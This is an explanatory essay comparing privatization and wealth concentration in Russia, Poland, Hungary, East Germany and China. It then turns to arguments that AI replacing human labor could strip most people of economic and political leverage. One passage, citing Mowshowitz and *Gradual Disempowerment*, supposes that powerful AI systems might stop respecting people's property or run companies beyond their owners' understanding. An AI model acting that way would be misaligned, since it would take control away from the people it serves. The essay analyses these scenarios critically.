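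The survey can't prove that the payments caused the growth, because a fast-growing firm has more money for bribes. Managers may also have guessed about their rivals' behavior. The ranking of countries only partly supports Hellman's theory. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that the World Bank named Azerbaijan, Ukraine, Kyrgyzstan and Moldova among the worst cases. Belarus and Uzbekistan scored low on influence-buying, apparently because their rulers left so little of the economy independent. This pattern fits the idea that half-reformed countries are the most vulnerable. But the bank also singled out Slovakia, which Hellman had put among the advanced reformers, so advanced reform did not always keep powerful firms from buying influence.

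Hellman and colleagues also found from the survey that the captors were mainly large new firms trying to compete with established ones. The older firms had inherited their ties to the state and often had influence without paying for it. Some captors had probably profited from the first reforms, as Hellman's theory would suggest, since its early winners included new bankers and traders. But others may have been latecomers buying influence to compete with those early winners.

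## Why outcomes differed between countries

Hellman's theory starts after a government has begun to reform. Frye, in *Building States and Markets After Communism*, objects that it doesn't explain why politicians in some countries took that difficult step while others held back. Perhaps the countries were already so different in 1989 that the method and speed of privatization mattered less than most people in the debate assume. If so, Russia might have ended up with a small group of very rich owners under almost any program, and Poland might have avoided this even with vouchers.

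### Differences that came before privatization

The number of years under communism can explain at most part of why outcomes differed. Communists had ruled Russia since 1917, but Poland and Hungary only since the late 1940s. A Pole who was 20 when private companies disappeared was about 60 in 1989 and could remember how they had worked, while hardly any Russian could. But the Soviet Union annexed both Estonia and most of what is now Moldova in the summer of 1940. Estonia later rebuilt its state institutions to govern a market, as Frye notes, while Moldova struggled with reform and became the poorest country in Europe.

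Oil and metals made many of Russia's fortunes, but resource wealth doesn't always end up with a few people. *From Soviets to Oligarchs* (Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman, 2017) compares Russia with Norway, also a large oil exporter. From 1990 to 2015, both countries ran trade surpluses of around 10 percent of national income a year. Norway built up a very large public fund. Russia's surpluses added up to more than 200 percent of a year's national income, but in 2015 its recorded foreign assets exceeded its foreign liabilities by only about 25 percent of national income. Capital flight accounts for much of the gap. The paper estimates that rich Russians held offshore wealth equal to about 85 percent of national income (range 55 to 100 percent).

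Natural resources increase the amount of money at stake, but who collects it depends a good deal on the state. Norway already had reliable courts and tax officials when it found oil. Ukraine had much less oil and gas than Russia, but oligarchs emerged there too.

State capacity is a government's ability to collect taxes, enforce its rules and control its own officials and property. Russia had little of it in 1992. But people tend to judge a state's strength by what happened later, which makes state capacity less convincing as an explanation for why outcomes differed. Polish managers were diverting assets in 1989 too, and Frye calls the Poland of the 1980s an economic "basket case". Few people at the time would have counted it among the strong states.

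The prospect of joining the European Union gave some governments another reason to build courts and regulators. Candidates had to show they had a working market economy and the rule of law, and to adopt a large body of EU legislation. These requirements rewarded politicians for passing rules that powerful owners disliked, and gave investors some confidence that the rules would last. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in 2004, while Russia never had a realistic prospect of membership.

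The prospect of EU membership did not prevent tunneling, in which Czech fund managers diverted company assets to themselves, since much of it happened while the country was preparing to join. The EU may have helped strengthen regulation afterward, since the Czech securities commission dates from 1998, the year membership talks began. The prospect of joining was also partly a result of earlier success, because the EU opened talks first with the countries that were reforming well.

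### Political polarization

Frye puts more weight on politics at the start of reform. He measures polarization by how far the president or prime minister and the largest opposition party in parliament disagree about economic policy. Polarization was high in Russia, where a strongly anticommunist president faced a parliament full of people who wanted to keep much of the old economy. It was low in Poland, where the former communists had become social democrats who favored markets and a generous welfare state.

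Polarization matters in his theory because reform works only if people invest in the new economy, and they won't if they expect the next government to reverse the policy. Suppose a factory owner can buy a machine for $1 million that will earn $300,000 a year for five years under present policy, or $1.5 million in all. If the opposition has an even chance of winning an election in two years and wiping out the remaining earnings, the expected return falls to $1.05 million, which is too little to justify the purchase after interest.

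When investment is low, so is tax revenue. A government needs support from its own followers and at least one other group. If it has plenty of revenue, it can win over pensioners, public employees and the unemployed by paying them. If it doesn't, it has to offer things that require no immediate cash, such as cheap shares, tax breaks and weak regulation, which appeal to factory managers and new businessmen. In this account, low revenue led to both Russia's rapid privatization and its weak regulators, so the speed was not an independent decision.

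Like Russia, Bulgaria had polarized politics, but with the sides reversed. In 1995 the former communists governed and faced a large anticommunist opposition. Privatization was slow, yet Frye finds the same tax breaks for well-placed firms, weak state institutions and low payments to people who depended on the state. If he is right, a slower program would not have spared Russia these problems as long as its politics stayed the same. He expects similar results in autocracies such as Uzbekistan, where rulers can take an investor's property without having to face the voters.

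Frye tests the theory with data from 25 countries between 1990 and 2004 and a 1999 survey of business leaders in 23 of them. Because bad reforms may themselves cause polarization, he takes each country's starting level of polarization from its first postcommunist election, which came before the reforms. This only partly solves the problem, since it works less well for later years. Countries where inequality jumped in the early 1990s were still highly polarized a decade later, and he accepts that it is hard to say which caused which.

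Communist parties in Poland and Hungary had experimented with markets for years before those first elections, which probably made it easier for them to become social democrats. Polarization may therefore be one way a country's earlier history affected its reforms, rather than a separate explanation.

### Poland, Hungary, East Germany and China

**Poland** freed most prices in January 1990 and opened its economy to trade and new private businesses. But it sold its larger companies slowly, and the state still owned more than half of them at the end of 1995. This weakens the argument that managers will steal everything unless a government privatizes at once. Tight budgets, strong unions and an early securities regulator gave Polish managers less freedom to steal than Russian ones. Frye adds that taxes on a lively new private sector paid for generous benefits, which kept support for reform from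 collapsing.

Poland's transition was fast in nearly everything except the sale of large companies, so it doesn't show that slowness is good in itself. Its record fits Frye's theory about as well as it fits the case for building legal controls first.

**Hungary** sold many of its largest companies for cash, often to foreign corporations. It had a strong reason to do so, because by 1990 it owed the rest of the world much more than it owned abroad. The results support the view that outside owners with money and experience would run companies better than insiders.

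Sales to foreigners also affect the distribution of income inside a country. Novokmet and colleagues point out that when the people with the highest capital incomes live abroad, they don't appear in the domestic statistics. Suppose a country's residents earn $100 billion a year, $10 billion of it going to the top 1 percent, and the state then sells companies that make $5 billion in profit. If members of the local top 1 percent buy the companies, their share of income rises from 10 percent to about 14 percent, leaving aside what they paid, but it stays at 10 percent if a German corporation buys them. Ownership of Hungary's companies could therefore be very concentrated without there being many Hungarian tycoons.

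Russia could not simply have copied this policy of selling to outsiders, which requires buyers who think they will be able to keep what they buy. Foreigners were not allowed to bid in the loans-for-shares auctions, and few wanted to take part in any other way. Treisman recounts that Boris Berezovsky looked for partners at Mercedes, at Daewoo and among New York investment bankers before bidding for Sibneft, and found none. Even in 1997, when the political risk was lower, the government had to postpone or cancel sales of stakes in five oil companies for lack of bids.

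**East Germany** privatized faster than almost any other country. A government agency, the Treuhandanstalt, sold or closed nearly all of the region's state companies between 1990 and the end of 1994. Most of the buyers were West German businesses. The region had adopted West Germany's company law, courts and currency in 1990, so buyers who looted companies faced judges who knew how to recognize it. No class of East German oligarchs appeared, which is strong evidence against the idea that speed alone produces them.

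The method was still hard on East Germans, because most of the jobs in those companies disappeared and local people ended up owning little of their region's industry. It also depended on a rich neighbor willing to pay for it and lend its officials, which no other postcommunist country had.

**China** began to reform in 1978 and never carried out a single large ownership transfer. Novokmet and colleagues estimate that private wealth in both China and Russia was slightly more than 100 percent of national income in 1980. By 2015 it had reached about 500 percent in China and 350 to 400 percent in Russia. Russian private wealth grew almost entirely at the expense of public wealth. China added much new wealth as well, partly because it saved 30 to 35 percent of its income while Russia saved 15 to 20 percent at most. The Chinese state still controlled most corporations.

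China's record supports those who favored gradual reform. It also conflicts with the arguments of several of their allies, because China had neither independent courts nor competitive elections, and for decades it had the kind of partly freed markets that Hellman thought would stop reform. Frye's theory predicts that fear of an unrestrained ruler will discourage investment under an autocracy, but Chinese investment was enormous. However, his evidence does not cover China, which has never held the kind of election he uses to measure polarization.

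The Chinese Communist Party's power to promote, dismiss or jail its managers probably explains much of the difference in outcomes between China and Russia. The Soviet government had lost control of its companies during its gradual reforms, so by 1992 Russia no longer had a state that could carry out slow reform as China did. China's one-party rule also kept political power in very few hands while private ownership spread, so its record is only partly encouraging for anyone worried about concentrated power.

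### Income at the top

Household surveys miss many very rich people. Novokmet and colleagues therefore corrected the Russian surveys with tax statistics on the number of people in each bracket of declared income, the highest being above 10 billion rubles a year. They also added an estimate of untaxed income from capital. By their estimates, the top 1 percent of Russians now receive 20 to 25 percent of all income. In Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic the figure is between 10 and 14 percent, and China's is closer to theirs than to Russia's.

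Newer figures from the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* give a similar ranking. They are for 2024 and show percentages of national income or household wealth, except in the last column, which is a rating from 0 to 20 of the quality of each country's inequality data.

| Country | Income share of top 1% | Income share of top 10% | Wealth share of top 1% | Data rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
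| Russia | 23.8 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 4.5 |
| China | 15.7 | 43.3 | 30.2 | 7 |
| Poland | 15.1 | 37.6 | 30.2 | 14.5 |
| Germany | 13.2 | 37.5 | 27.7 | 13 |

The German row is a poor guide to East Germany, where only a small part of the population lives. Poland and China have almost the same shares at the very top, although Poland is a democracy that sold its companies slowly and China is a one-party state that kept most of them. Russia's shares are very different from both. In Norway, the other big oil exporter, the top 1 percent receive 9.3 percent of income.

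Russia also has the worst data in the table. Neef (2020), in *What's New About Income Inequality in Russia (1980-2019)?*, suggests a margin of 3 percentage points either way for Russian income shares. She put the top tenth's share at 46 percent in 2019, compared with 36 percent in Eastern Europe, so the gap is large even at the bottom of that range. The Eastern European figure treats the region as one population, so it includes differences between rich and poor countries, which should, if anything, make the region look more unequal. Wealth estimates are much weaker. When Novokmet and colleagues made theirs, the only usable source on rich Russians' wealth was the *Forbes* list of billionaires.

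Inequality was roughly the same in Russia and Eastern Europe during the 1980s, so the gap between them must have opened later. Novokmet and colleagues relate it to Russia's privatization strategy. They think Russia issued vouchers so quickly, and in such chaotic conditions, that small groups could buy up large numbers of them cheaply, and that favorable deals such as loans for shares then concentrated ownership further. They say privatization was not the only cause. Differences in pay probably mattered too, but the Russian tax data don't separate wages from profits.

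Treisman's count of billionaires is a good reason to doubt part of this story, because only 8 of the 87 Russians on the 2008 *Forbes* list had taken part in loans for shares. He attributes most of the new fortunes to rising commodity prices, the restructuring of companies and the stock market boom that followed. His count makes it very hard to blame loans for shares alone for Russia's inequality. It is much weaker evidence against the argument about vouchers, because he doesn't trace how the other 79 got their first companies, and a boom in share prices makes billionaires only of people who already own a lot of shares. Many of the 79 could have bought their companies from workers or at voucher auctions, or from someone who had done so.

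The timing gives some support to each side. Novokmet and colleagues estimate that the top 1 percent's share rose from less than 6 percent in 1989 to about 16 percent in 1996, when both the voucher program and the loans-for-shares auctions were over. It then climbed to more than 26 percent in 2008 before falling back to between 20 and 22 percent. Half of the increase up to 2008 came after the main transfers. Government decisions in those later years also helped the rich, including a 13 percent flat income tax introduced in 2001.

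Even the early increase had other causes. Prices rose nearly 5,000-fold between 1990 and 1996, while many pensions and low wages lagged behind. The share of income going to the poorer half of the population fell from about 30 percent to less than 10 percent, then recovered to 15 percent by 1998. That loss raised the richer half's share by the same amount, and would have done so whoever owned the factories. Most of this shift happened before loans for shares could have had any effect. Treisman reports that the poverty rate in Russia averaged 28 percent in the four years before the scheme and 24 percent in the four years after it.

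The estimates are least certain for the years of privatization, so the exact path through the 1990s should not be given much weight. Russian tax statistics of this kind begin in 2008, and Neef (2021) explains in *2021 DINA Update for the Russian Federation* that the corrections for 1980 to 2007 come from extending the later pattern backward. It is fairly safe to conclude that Russia became much more unequal at the top than its neighbors did, and that the way it privatized contributed, but we can't tell from these figures whether it accounts for most of the gap or a small part of it.

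Wealth in Russia has also stayed concentrated. According to The Moscow Times' *Income Inequality in Russia Approaching Record Highs, Research Group Says* (2026), this year's *Forbes* list included a record 155 Russians, with a combined wealth of $695.5 billion. By then, more than thirty years had passed since the first voucher auctions, and a president hostile to independent oligarchs had held power for a quarter of a century.

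Poland and its neighbors were not especially equal either. *Determinants of inequality in transition countries* (2022) notes that wealth inequality in some Eastern European countries is among the highest in Europe. It lists market reforms, the growth of private capital and weak redistribution as the main reasons inequality rose across the region. These factors were present in nearly every country, so they explain the general increase better than Russia's much larger one.

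### Companies under new owners

Income shares show who gained, but not whether the new owners ran their companies well. The best evidence on that comes from Brown, Earle and Telegdy's *The Productivity Effects of Privatization* (2005), which covers nearly every manufacturing firm that was originally state-owned in Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine. It measures multifactor productivity, or how much a firm produces from a given amount of labor, equipment and other inputs.

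Buyers tend to choose promising firms, which can make privatization look better than it is. Suppose a firm's productivity has been growing 3 percent a year faster than its industry's, and a sale doesn't change that. If we compare average productivity in the five years before the sale with the average in the five years after, the new owner will appear to have raised it by about 16 percent. Brown and colleagues dealt with this by allowing each firm to have its own trend as well as its own starting level.

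The correction makes a large difference. An earlier version of the study, *Does Privatization Raise Productivity?*, allowed for differences in firms' productivity levels but not in their trends. The table shows the estimated percentage effect of majority private ownership on productivity under each approach.

| Country | Allowing for levels only | Allowing for levels and trends |
|---|---|---|
| Romania | 28 | 15 |
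| Hungary | 22 | 8 |
| Ukraine | 3 | 2 |
| Russia | −4 | −3 |

Under the stricter approach, most of the apparent gain in Hungary disappears, presumably because investors there had picked firms that were already improving, but the ranking of the four countries stays the same. Foreign buyers did much better than domestic ones in every country, with gains of 18 to 35 percent under the same approach.

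Speed explains little of the difference between countries. Russia privatized fast and Ukraine delayed, but domestic owners achieved almost nothing in either country. Weak institutions seem to explain those two cases better, although Romania is hard to fit to this explanation, since few observers would have rated its courts or regulators above Hungary's. The results under foreign owners suggest that the buyer matters even where institutions are poor. A foreign corporation brings its own technology, accountants and export markets, and relies less on the local stock market and banks.

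The gains under domestic owners began within a year in Hungary, Romania and Ukraine but took five years to appear in Russia. This delay fits the evidence from the oil industry, where owners fought for control before they invested. Because of it, any study of Russia ending in the late 1990s would have judged the new owners too early.

### Mass privatization and national growth

Studies of whole economies disagree more sharply. In *Mass Privatization, State Capacity, and Economic Growth in Post-Communist Countries*, Hamm, King and Stuckler (2012) compared 25 countries between 1990 and 2000 and found that mass privatization reduced growth, weakened the state and made property less secure. They blame a shock to government budgets. A state that gives its companies away loses their profits and receives no sale price. If the new owners also hide their income from tax authorities, the government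 has less to spend on the judges and regulators who might have restrained them.

*Methods of Privatization and Economic Growth in Transition Economies* (2005) had reported nearly the opposite. In 23 countries from 1990 to 2003, mass privatization was associated with faster growth afterward, while other methods had no significant effect. The suggested reason is the one Russia's reformers gave, that a quick transfer cut the ties between companies and politicians.

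The studies' different end dates may account for some of the disagreement. Russia's economy began to recover only in 1998–99, so a study that stops in 2000 covers almost all of the slump and little of the boom. A study that runs three years longer covers more of the boom, but also a rise in oil prices that had nothing to do with vouchers.

The studies also depend on which countries researchers classify as having had mass privatization, and some cases are hard to classify. Russia gave every citizen a voucher, but the World Bank counted most Russian privatizations as insider buyouts. Novokmet and colleagues describe Czech privatization as gradual, although the Czech voucher program is the usual example of rapid privatization. They looked at the public share of all national wealth, which includes roads and public buildings, and the Czech state owns an unusually large amount of those.

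Such choices can change the result. In 2009 Stuckler and King, with Martin McKee, claimed that mass privatization was a crucial cause of differences in adult death rates among postcommunist countries. Earle and Gehlbach, in *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, found that the correlation did not hold when they recalculated the measure of mass privatization, or when they allowed a short lag before policies took effect. The later paper on growth deals with a different outcome, so this doesn't refute it, but it is a reason for caution about any result that rests on a couple of dozen countries and a disputed label. For now, the evidence on national growth doesn't favor either side.

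### Why the causes are hard to separate

There are only about 25 post-communist countries, and the conditions that might explain why some did better tend to occur together. The countries nearest to Western Europe mostly had fewer years of communism, less oil, milder politics and a chance of joining the EU. They also attracted more foreign buyers. With so few countries and so much overlap, statistical analysis can't reliably separate the effects of these conditions.

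Governments also chose their methods to suit their circumstances. If weak states always gave companies away and lost 30 percent of their output, while strong states always sold them and lost 15 percent, giveaways would appear to reduce output by an extra 15 percentage points, even if state weakness caused the entire difference. An economist could try to correct for this by comparing only countries with equally strong states. But if Hamm and colleagues are right that giveaways themselves weaken the state, this correction would hide some of the harm giveaways did. Measuring state strength before privatization would avoid the problem, but hardly anyone was collecting such data in 1989.

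Countries that break the usual pattern are therefore more informative than another average. East Germany had a strong state and avoided domestic oligarchs despite a fast transfer, while Ukraine had a weak state and ended up with oligarchs despite a slow one. Together with Russia and Poland, these cases suggest that speed mattered less than whether anyone could restrain the people taking over the companies. The Communist Party did this in China, a regulator and tight budgets did it in Poland, and West German courts did it in East Germany. The Czech Republic shows that a reasonably capable state is not enough if its government decides not to use its powers, although even there the top 1 percent's share stayed far below Russia's.

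Four countries are weak evidence for such a conclusion, and each was unusual in other ways. Even if it is right, the method of sale may also have mattered, since outside buyers did well almost everywhere.

The table compares the main explanations with six cases. It leaves out Russia because all the explanations fit it, as expected, since most were devised with Russia in mind. "Fits" means wealth became either more or less concentrated among domestic owners, as the explanation predicts. "Mixed" means the evidence points both ways, and a dash means the explanation doesn't apply.

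| Explanation of concentrated wealth | Ukraine | Poland | Hungary | Czech Republic | East Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast transfer | Against | Fits | Unclear | Mixed | Against | Fits |
| Delay, which gives insiders time to steal | Fits | Against | Unclear | Mixed | Fits | Against |
| Privileges for insiders in the sale | Fits | Mixed | Fits | Mixed | Fits | Unclear |
| Weak courts and regulators | Fits | Fits | Fits | Mixed | Fits | Against |
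| Early winners who block reform | Fits | Fits | Fits | Mixed | – | Against |
| A state that can't control its companies | Fits | Mixed | Fits | Mixed | Fits | Fits |
| Oil and minerals | Against | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| No prospect of joining the EU | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Against |
| Political polarization | Fits | Fits | Fits | Unclear | – | Against |

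## What happens to power when labor is no longer needed

The new owners of post-communist factories still needed workers, and every government in the region still needed taxpayers. AI might end both needs. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that this alone could leave most people with little power, even if nobody rigged an auction or stole from a company.

### Why states and companies might stop investing in people

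Drago and Laine's argument has five steps.

1. AI systems learn to do office work more cheaply than people. A company first stops hiring junior staff, then lays them off, and later replaces their managers. Companies that refuse lose business to those that don't. Robots eventually do the same to manual work.
2. Money that used to go to wages goes to AI companies and to the owners of chips, energy, land and robots.
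3. Governments collect less tax from workers and more from these companies.
4. Schools and other public services no longer pay for themselves by making people more productive, so governments have less reason to provide them.
5. People can't bargain by withholding their work, and talented people without money can't rise by working. Most people depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the capital.

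The fourth step treats a government as an investor. Suppose a government spends $150,000 to educate a child, who then pays $400,000 more in taxes over a lifetime. Even a government that cares nothing for the child gains $250,000. If AI reduces the extra taxes to $30,000, the government loses $120,000 and will pay for the education only if it has another motive.

Governments often have reasons besides labor to support people. Pensions and medical care for the old are among the largest expenses of most rich democracies, though few recipients will work again. Pensioners and their children vote, and Drago and Laine accept that votes, like labor, give people power.

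*Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to doubt that votes would be enough. People influence companies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but also because these institutions need them to function. The paper argues that if institutions stopped needing people, deliberate influence would weaken too. This could happen without anyone planning it. Companies that replace workers would have both the money and the motive to lobby for rules that let them replace more. Students who expected AI to take a job would stop training for it, making the people already doing it easier to replace.

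Drago and Laine worry mostly about rich and powerful people, while *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that the rich and powerful could lose control too. If AI systems make investment decisions faster than anyone can follow, an owner may have a legal right to the profits but little idea of what the company is doing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios and points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence.

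Rich countries are still far from the third step. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, the journalist Dorrell reports that taxes on employment made up just over 67 percent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes brought in only 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022.

### Income that moves without a sale

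The second step could make incomes much more unequal without any change in ownership. Suppose the richest 1 percent of a country own 35 percent of its capital and earn 10 percent of its wages, while the poorer half own 2 percent of the capital and earn 25 percent of the wages. If labor's share of national income is 60 percent, the top 1 percent receive 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 35 = 20 percent of that income. The table repeats the calculation for lower labor shares.

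| Labor share (%) | Income share of top 1 percent (%) | Income share of poorer half (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20.0 | 15.8 |
| 40 | 25.0 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 30.0 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 33.8 | 3.2 |

If labor's share of national income fell to 5 percent, the top 1 percent would receive about 34 percent of that income, even with no change in who owns assets. That is well above the World Inequality Lab's figure of 24 percent for Russia in 2024.

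The poorer half lose about four-fifths of their share of national income. AI might make the whole economy much larger, but national income would have to grow about fivefold for them to earn as much as they did at the start. People with no capital would do worse than the average for that half.

In this example, the top 1 percent's share can't rise above 35 percent unless they come to own more of the capital, because 35 percent is the share of it they own now.

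### Countries that live on oil

Drago and Laine compare a future AI economy to an oil-rich rentier state, which can neglect its people's education and health without losing much revenue. Such a state needs only enough workers, roads and soldiers to extract and ship its oil.

Rentier states differ widely, however, in how they have treated their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Most people there remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the oil money.

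Eibl and Hertog expect rulers to keep oil revenue for themselves unless they see a threat to their rule. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a rebellion, so he had a reason to buy support. People the government didn't need as taxpayers still received schools and hospitals, which counts against a simple version of the intelligence curse. But rulers would have little reason to provide such services if AI-run police and armies made rebellion hopeless.

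Norway, which had a capable state before it found oil, is the best-known exception. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the healthiest and best educated in the world. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with strong democracies did not.

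Norway is a weaker test than it appears, because its government gets only about 30 percent of its revenue from oil. Most of the rest depends on people's work and spending, so Norwegians never lost their economic leverage. Saudi Arabia, where oil provides about 75 percent of revenue, is closer to the situation Drago and Laine fear. Many Saudis have received generous benefits but can't vote their rulers out.

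Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the oil curse. Oil can run out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries. An oil state also still needs people for its army and civil service, and AI might replace those people too.

### Whether the rich would keep pulling ahead

The table above holds the rich's share of capital constant. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that once AI can do all the work, ownership would become more and more concentrated. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without strong redistribution because rich people save more and earn higher returns.

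Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital has needed labor. As owners add machines, each new one earns less, just as a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. The workers who run the machines become more valuable, so wages rise and inequality falls. Robots that can run other machines would remove this limit on inequality.

Economists measure how easily capital replaces labor by the elasticity of substitution, or σ. If wages rise 10 percent compared with the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, σ is 2. In the standard formula, when capital per worker quadruples, the ratio of capital income to wages changes by a factor of

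4^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose capital receives 40 percent of income, and the amount of capital then quadruples while labor stays fixed. The effect on capital's share depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily machines can replace workers. If σ is 0.5, capital's share falls to about 14 percent, because the extra machines lack workers to run them. If σ is 2, its share rises to about 57 percent. Most estimates for the past are well below 1, but Trammell and Patel expect AI to push σ above 1.

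After that, small differences in saving or returns would add up. If the top 1 percent own 35 percent of all capital and their capital grows by 10 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 8 percent, they will own about 57 percent after fifty years. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to earn higher returns partly because many fast-growing companies are private and accept money only from large investors. They think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 63, in South Africa in 2014.

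In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) replies that capital's share can rise a long way without reaching 100 percent. Wages would become negligible only if there were no task left in which it pays to hire a person, or if capital kept earning enough to attract new investment however much of it people accumulated. He doubts the second condition partly because AI equipment goes out of date quickly. If a $100,000 robot loses a tenth of its value each year, an investor who wants a 5 percent return needs it to earn $15,000 a year. If better models cut its value by 40 percent a year, it has to earn $45,000. Faster progress therefore makes AI more useful but also makes it harder for the stock of AI capital to grow without limit.

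Albrecht's reply is convincing against the claim that the labor share must fall to zero, but less convincing against the worry about power. He thinks capital's share could settle at around 70 percent. In the illustration above, that would give the top 1 percent 27.5 percent of income, more than halfway from 20 to 34 percent.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions but doubts them. If AI systems could own property, they would probably invest it better than people do and end up with most of it. If they couldn't, he sees no reason why powerful systems, or the people controlling them, would go on respecting everyone's shares and land titles. He expects voters to redistribute a great deal if they still control the government. Without that control, anyone who lacks capital would live on charity.

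### Human work, cheap goods, taxes and heirs

People may continue to pay for some human work. According to Dorrell, the economist Daniel Susskind suggests that we might prefer human artists, teachers and psychologists, or think it wrong to leave medicine and politics to machines. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want a human teacher, but somebody has to fund the school. This assumes that parents have no money of their own, which would be true of some families but not of those with a lot of capital. Such jobs could support many people, but would give them less leverage than work has given before, because owners whose AI systems kept running could manage for a long time without these workers.

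Wages could also rise for years before they fell. In a model Dorrell describes, the economists Korinek and Suh find that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough and people always have more complex work to do. If there is a limit to what people can do and AI reaches it, wages collapse. They can collapse even earlier if automation outpaces investment in new equipment. Rising pay in the early years would therefore not prove that workers were safe.

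The investor Garry Tan argued, in reply to Trammell and Patel, that open markets would help people more than redistribution. If many companies sold similar AI systems, none could charge much above cost, and customers would get most of the benefit. If prices fell by 90 percent, an income of $5,000 would buy what $50,000 buys now. But someone with no wage and no capital would have nothing to spend, and the price of land or energy might rise as AI companies bid for it.

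Companies also need customers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy. Drago and Laine think companies could do without most of those customers by selling to each other, to governments and to the rich. A chain of cafés might go out of business while a power company grew. This is possible, but what the economy produces would have to change enormously, and companies that sell to ordinary people would have strong reasons to resist that change.

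Voters could tax capital and share out the proceeds. In the illustration, when the labor share is 5 percent, a tax of about 14 percent on capital income would restore the poorer half to their original 15.8 percent of national income, if they received all the revenue and owners did not move their capital abroad. Trammell and Patel think such taxes would be easier to justify than today's, since income would no longer reward hard work. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* calls it fairly likely that voters would turn against the very rich once economic growth no longer depended on them.

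Drago and Laine are more pessimistic, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes every large reduction in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. But voters would not need such a large reduction if they acted early enough to keep inequality from rising.

*Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different problem with redistribution. A government that relies on income taxes loses revenue when it impoverishes its workers. If the government instead gets its money from AI companies and people live on government payments, it saves money by cutting those payments. Redistribution would then protect people's incomes while making them more dependent on whoever controls the state.

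Fortunes can also shrink over the generations. Astral Codex Ten notes that if a tycoon has four children and each has four more, each grandchild inherits a sixteenth of the fortune. But money that grows by 5 percent a year more than quadruples in thirty years, so if the family spent none of the returns, four heirs could each receive as much as their parent once had. Trammell and Patel admit that heirs have often squandered their money, but they expect more families to use trusts that prevent this. The families that save the most would gradually own a larger share of wealth, even if many others spent everything.

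### The American labor share in late 2026

Labor is receiving an unusually small share of American income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labor share in nonfarm business at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) uses a broader measure and reports that employees' pay and benefits across the whole economy were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the same quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

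Most of the decline in U.S. workers' share of income came before today's AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share in nonfarm business was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, dates the start of the fall to 2001. Some researchers think AI is already holding down pay, Phillips notes, but we can't tell from these figures whether they are right.

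Real hourly pay in nonfarm business rose 1.0 percent over the year, while output per hour rose 2.1 percent. Total hours worked rose 0.2 percent, so businesses as a whole had not yet begun to do without human labor. If AI were making labor inessential, we would expect hours or real pay to fall eventually, but both rose that year.

In the illustration, the top 1 percent gain a quarter of a percentage point of national income for every point that labor loses. At that rate, the fall in labor's share from 66.2 to 53.0 percent would have raised theirs by about 3 points over more than sixty years. Drago and Laine fear a much larger and faster change, which these figures neither confirm nor rule out.

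### Unpaid workers in Russia

Drago and Laine, like *Gradual Disempowerment*, assume that people have been fairly safe because others needed their work. Russia in the 1990s is a good test of this assumption. Its factories, mines and schools could not run without workers, yet they often failed to pay them. At the worst point, in 1998, employers owed overdue wages to more than half of Russian employees, typically several months' pay. Some factories gave workers their own products instead.

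Late wages were not always theft, since many companies had customers who didn't pay, and the government was late paying its suppliers and its own staff. But paying late also saved employers money. If prices rise 5 percent a month, a wage that arrives six months late has lost about a quarter of its value.

Most people kept going to work. Russia had thousands of strikes a year in the late 1990s, but teachers called most of them, and school closures did not hurt the owners of oil companies. Workers also owned many shares, but this gave them little power, and they had almost no influence on the loans-for-shares program.

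Workers were in a weak position for several reasons. Output had fallen by roughly 40 percent since the end of the Soviet Union, but employment had fallen much less, so many factories had more workers than they needed. A manager with a warehouse full of unsold goods had little to fear from a strike. Workers couldn't easily threaten to leave either, because other employers were also behind on wages and many families depended on the factory for housing or child care. The old Soviet unions, which still had most union members, spent much of their effort handing out benefits and often sided with management.

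The protesters who disrupted other people's business got the most attention. In May 1998, unpaid coal miners blocked railways, including the Trans-Siberian line. Ministers hurried to negotiate and promised them money, but much of it had not arrived by July, so the miners blocked the tracks again. Trammell and Patel suggest that people who aren't needed for production might keep some power if they can do enough damage. The miners are a mild example, since the government cared much more about the trains than about the coal.

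Voting also helped workers for a while. Before the 1996 election, Yeltsin ordered the government to pay its overdue wages, and it paid much of what it owed. Unpaid wages grew again after he won.

The need for their labor therefore protected Russians much less than one would expect from Drago and Laine's argument. Workers were indispensable as a group, but each owner employed only some of them, and they were less well organized than Polish workers had been in the late 1980s.

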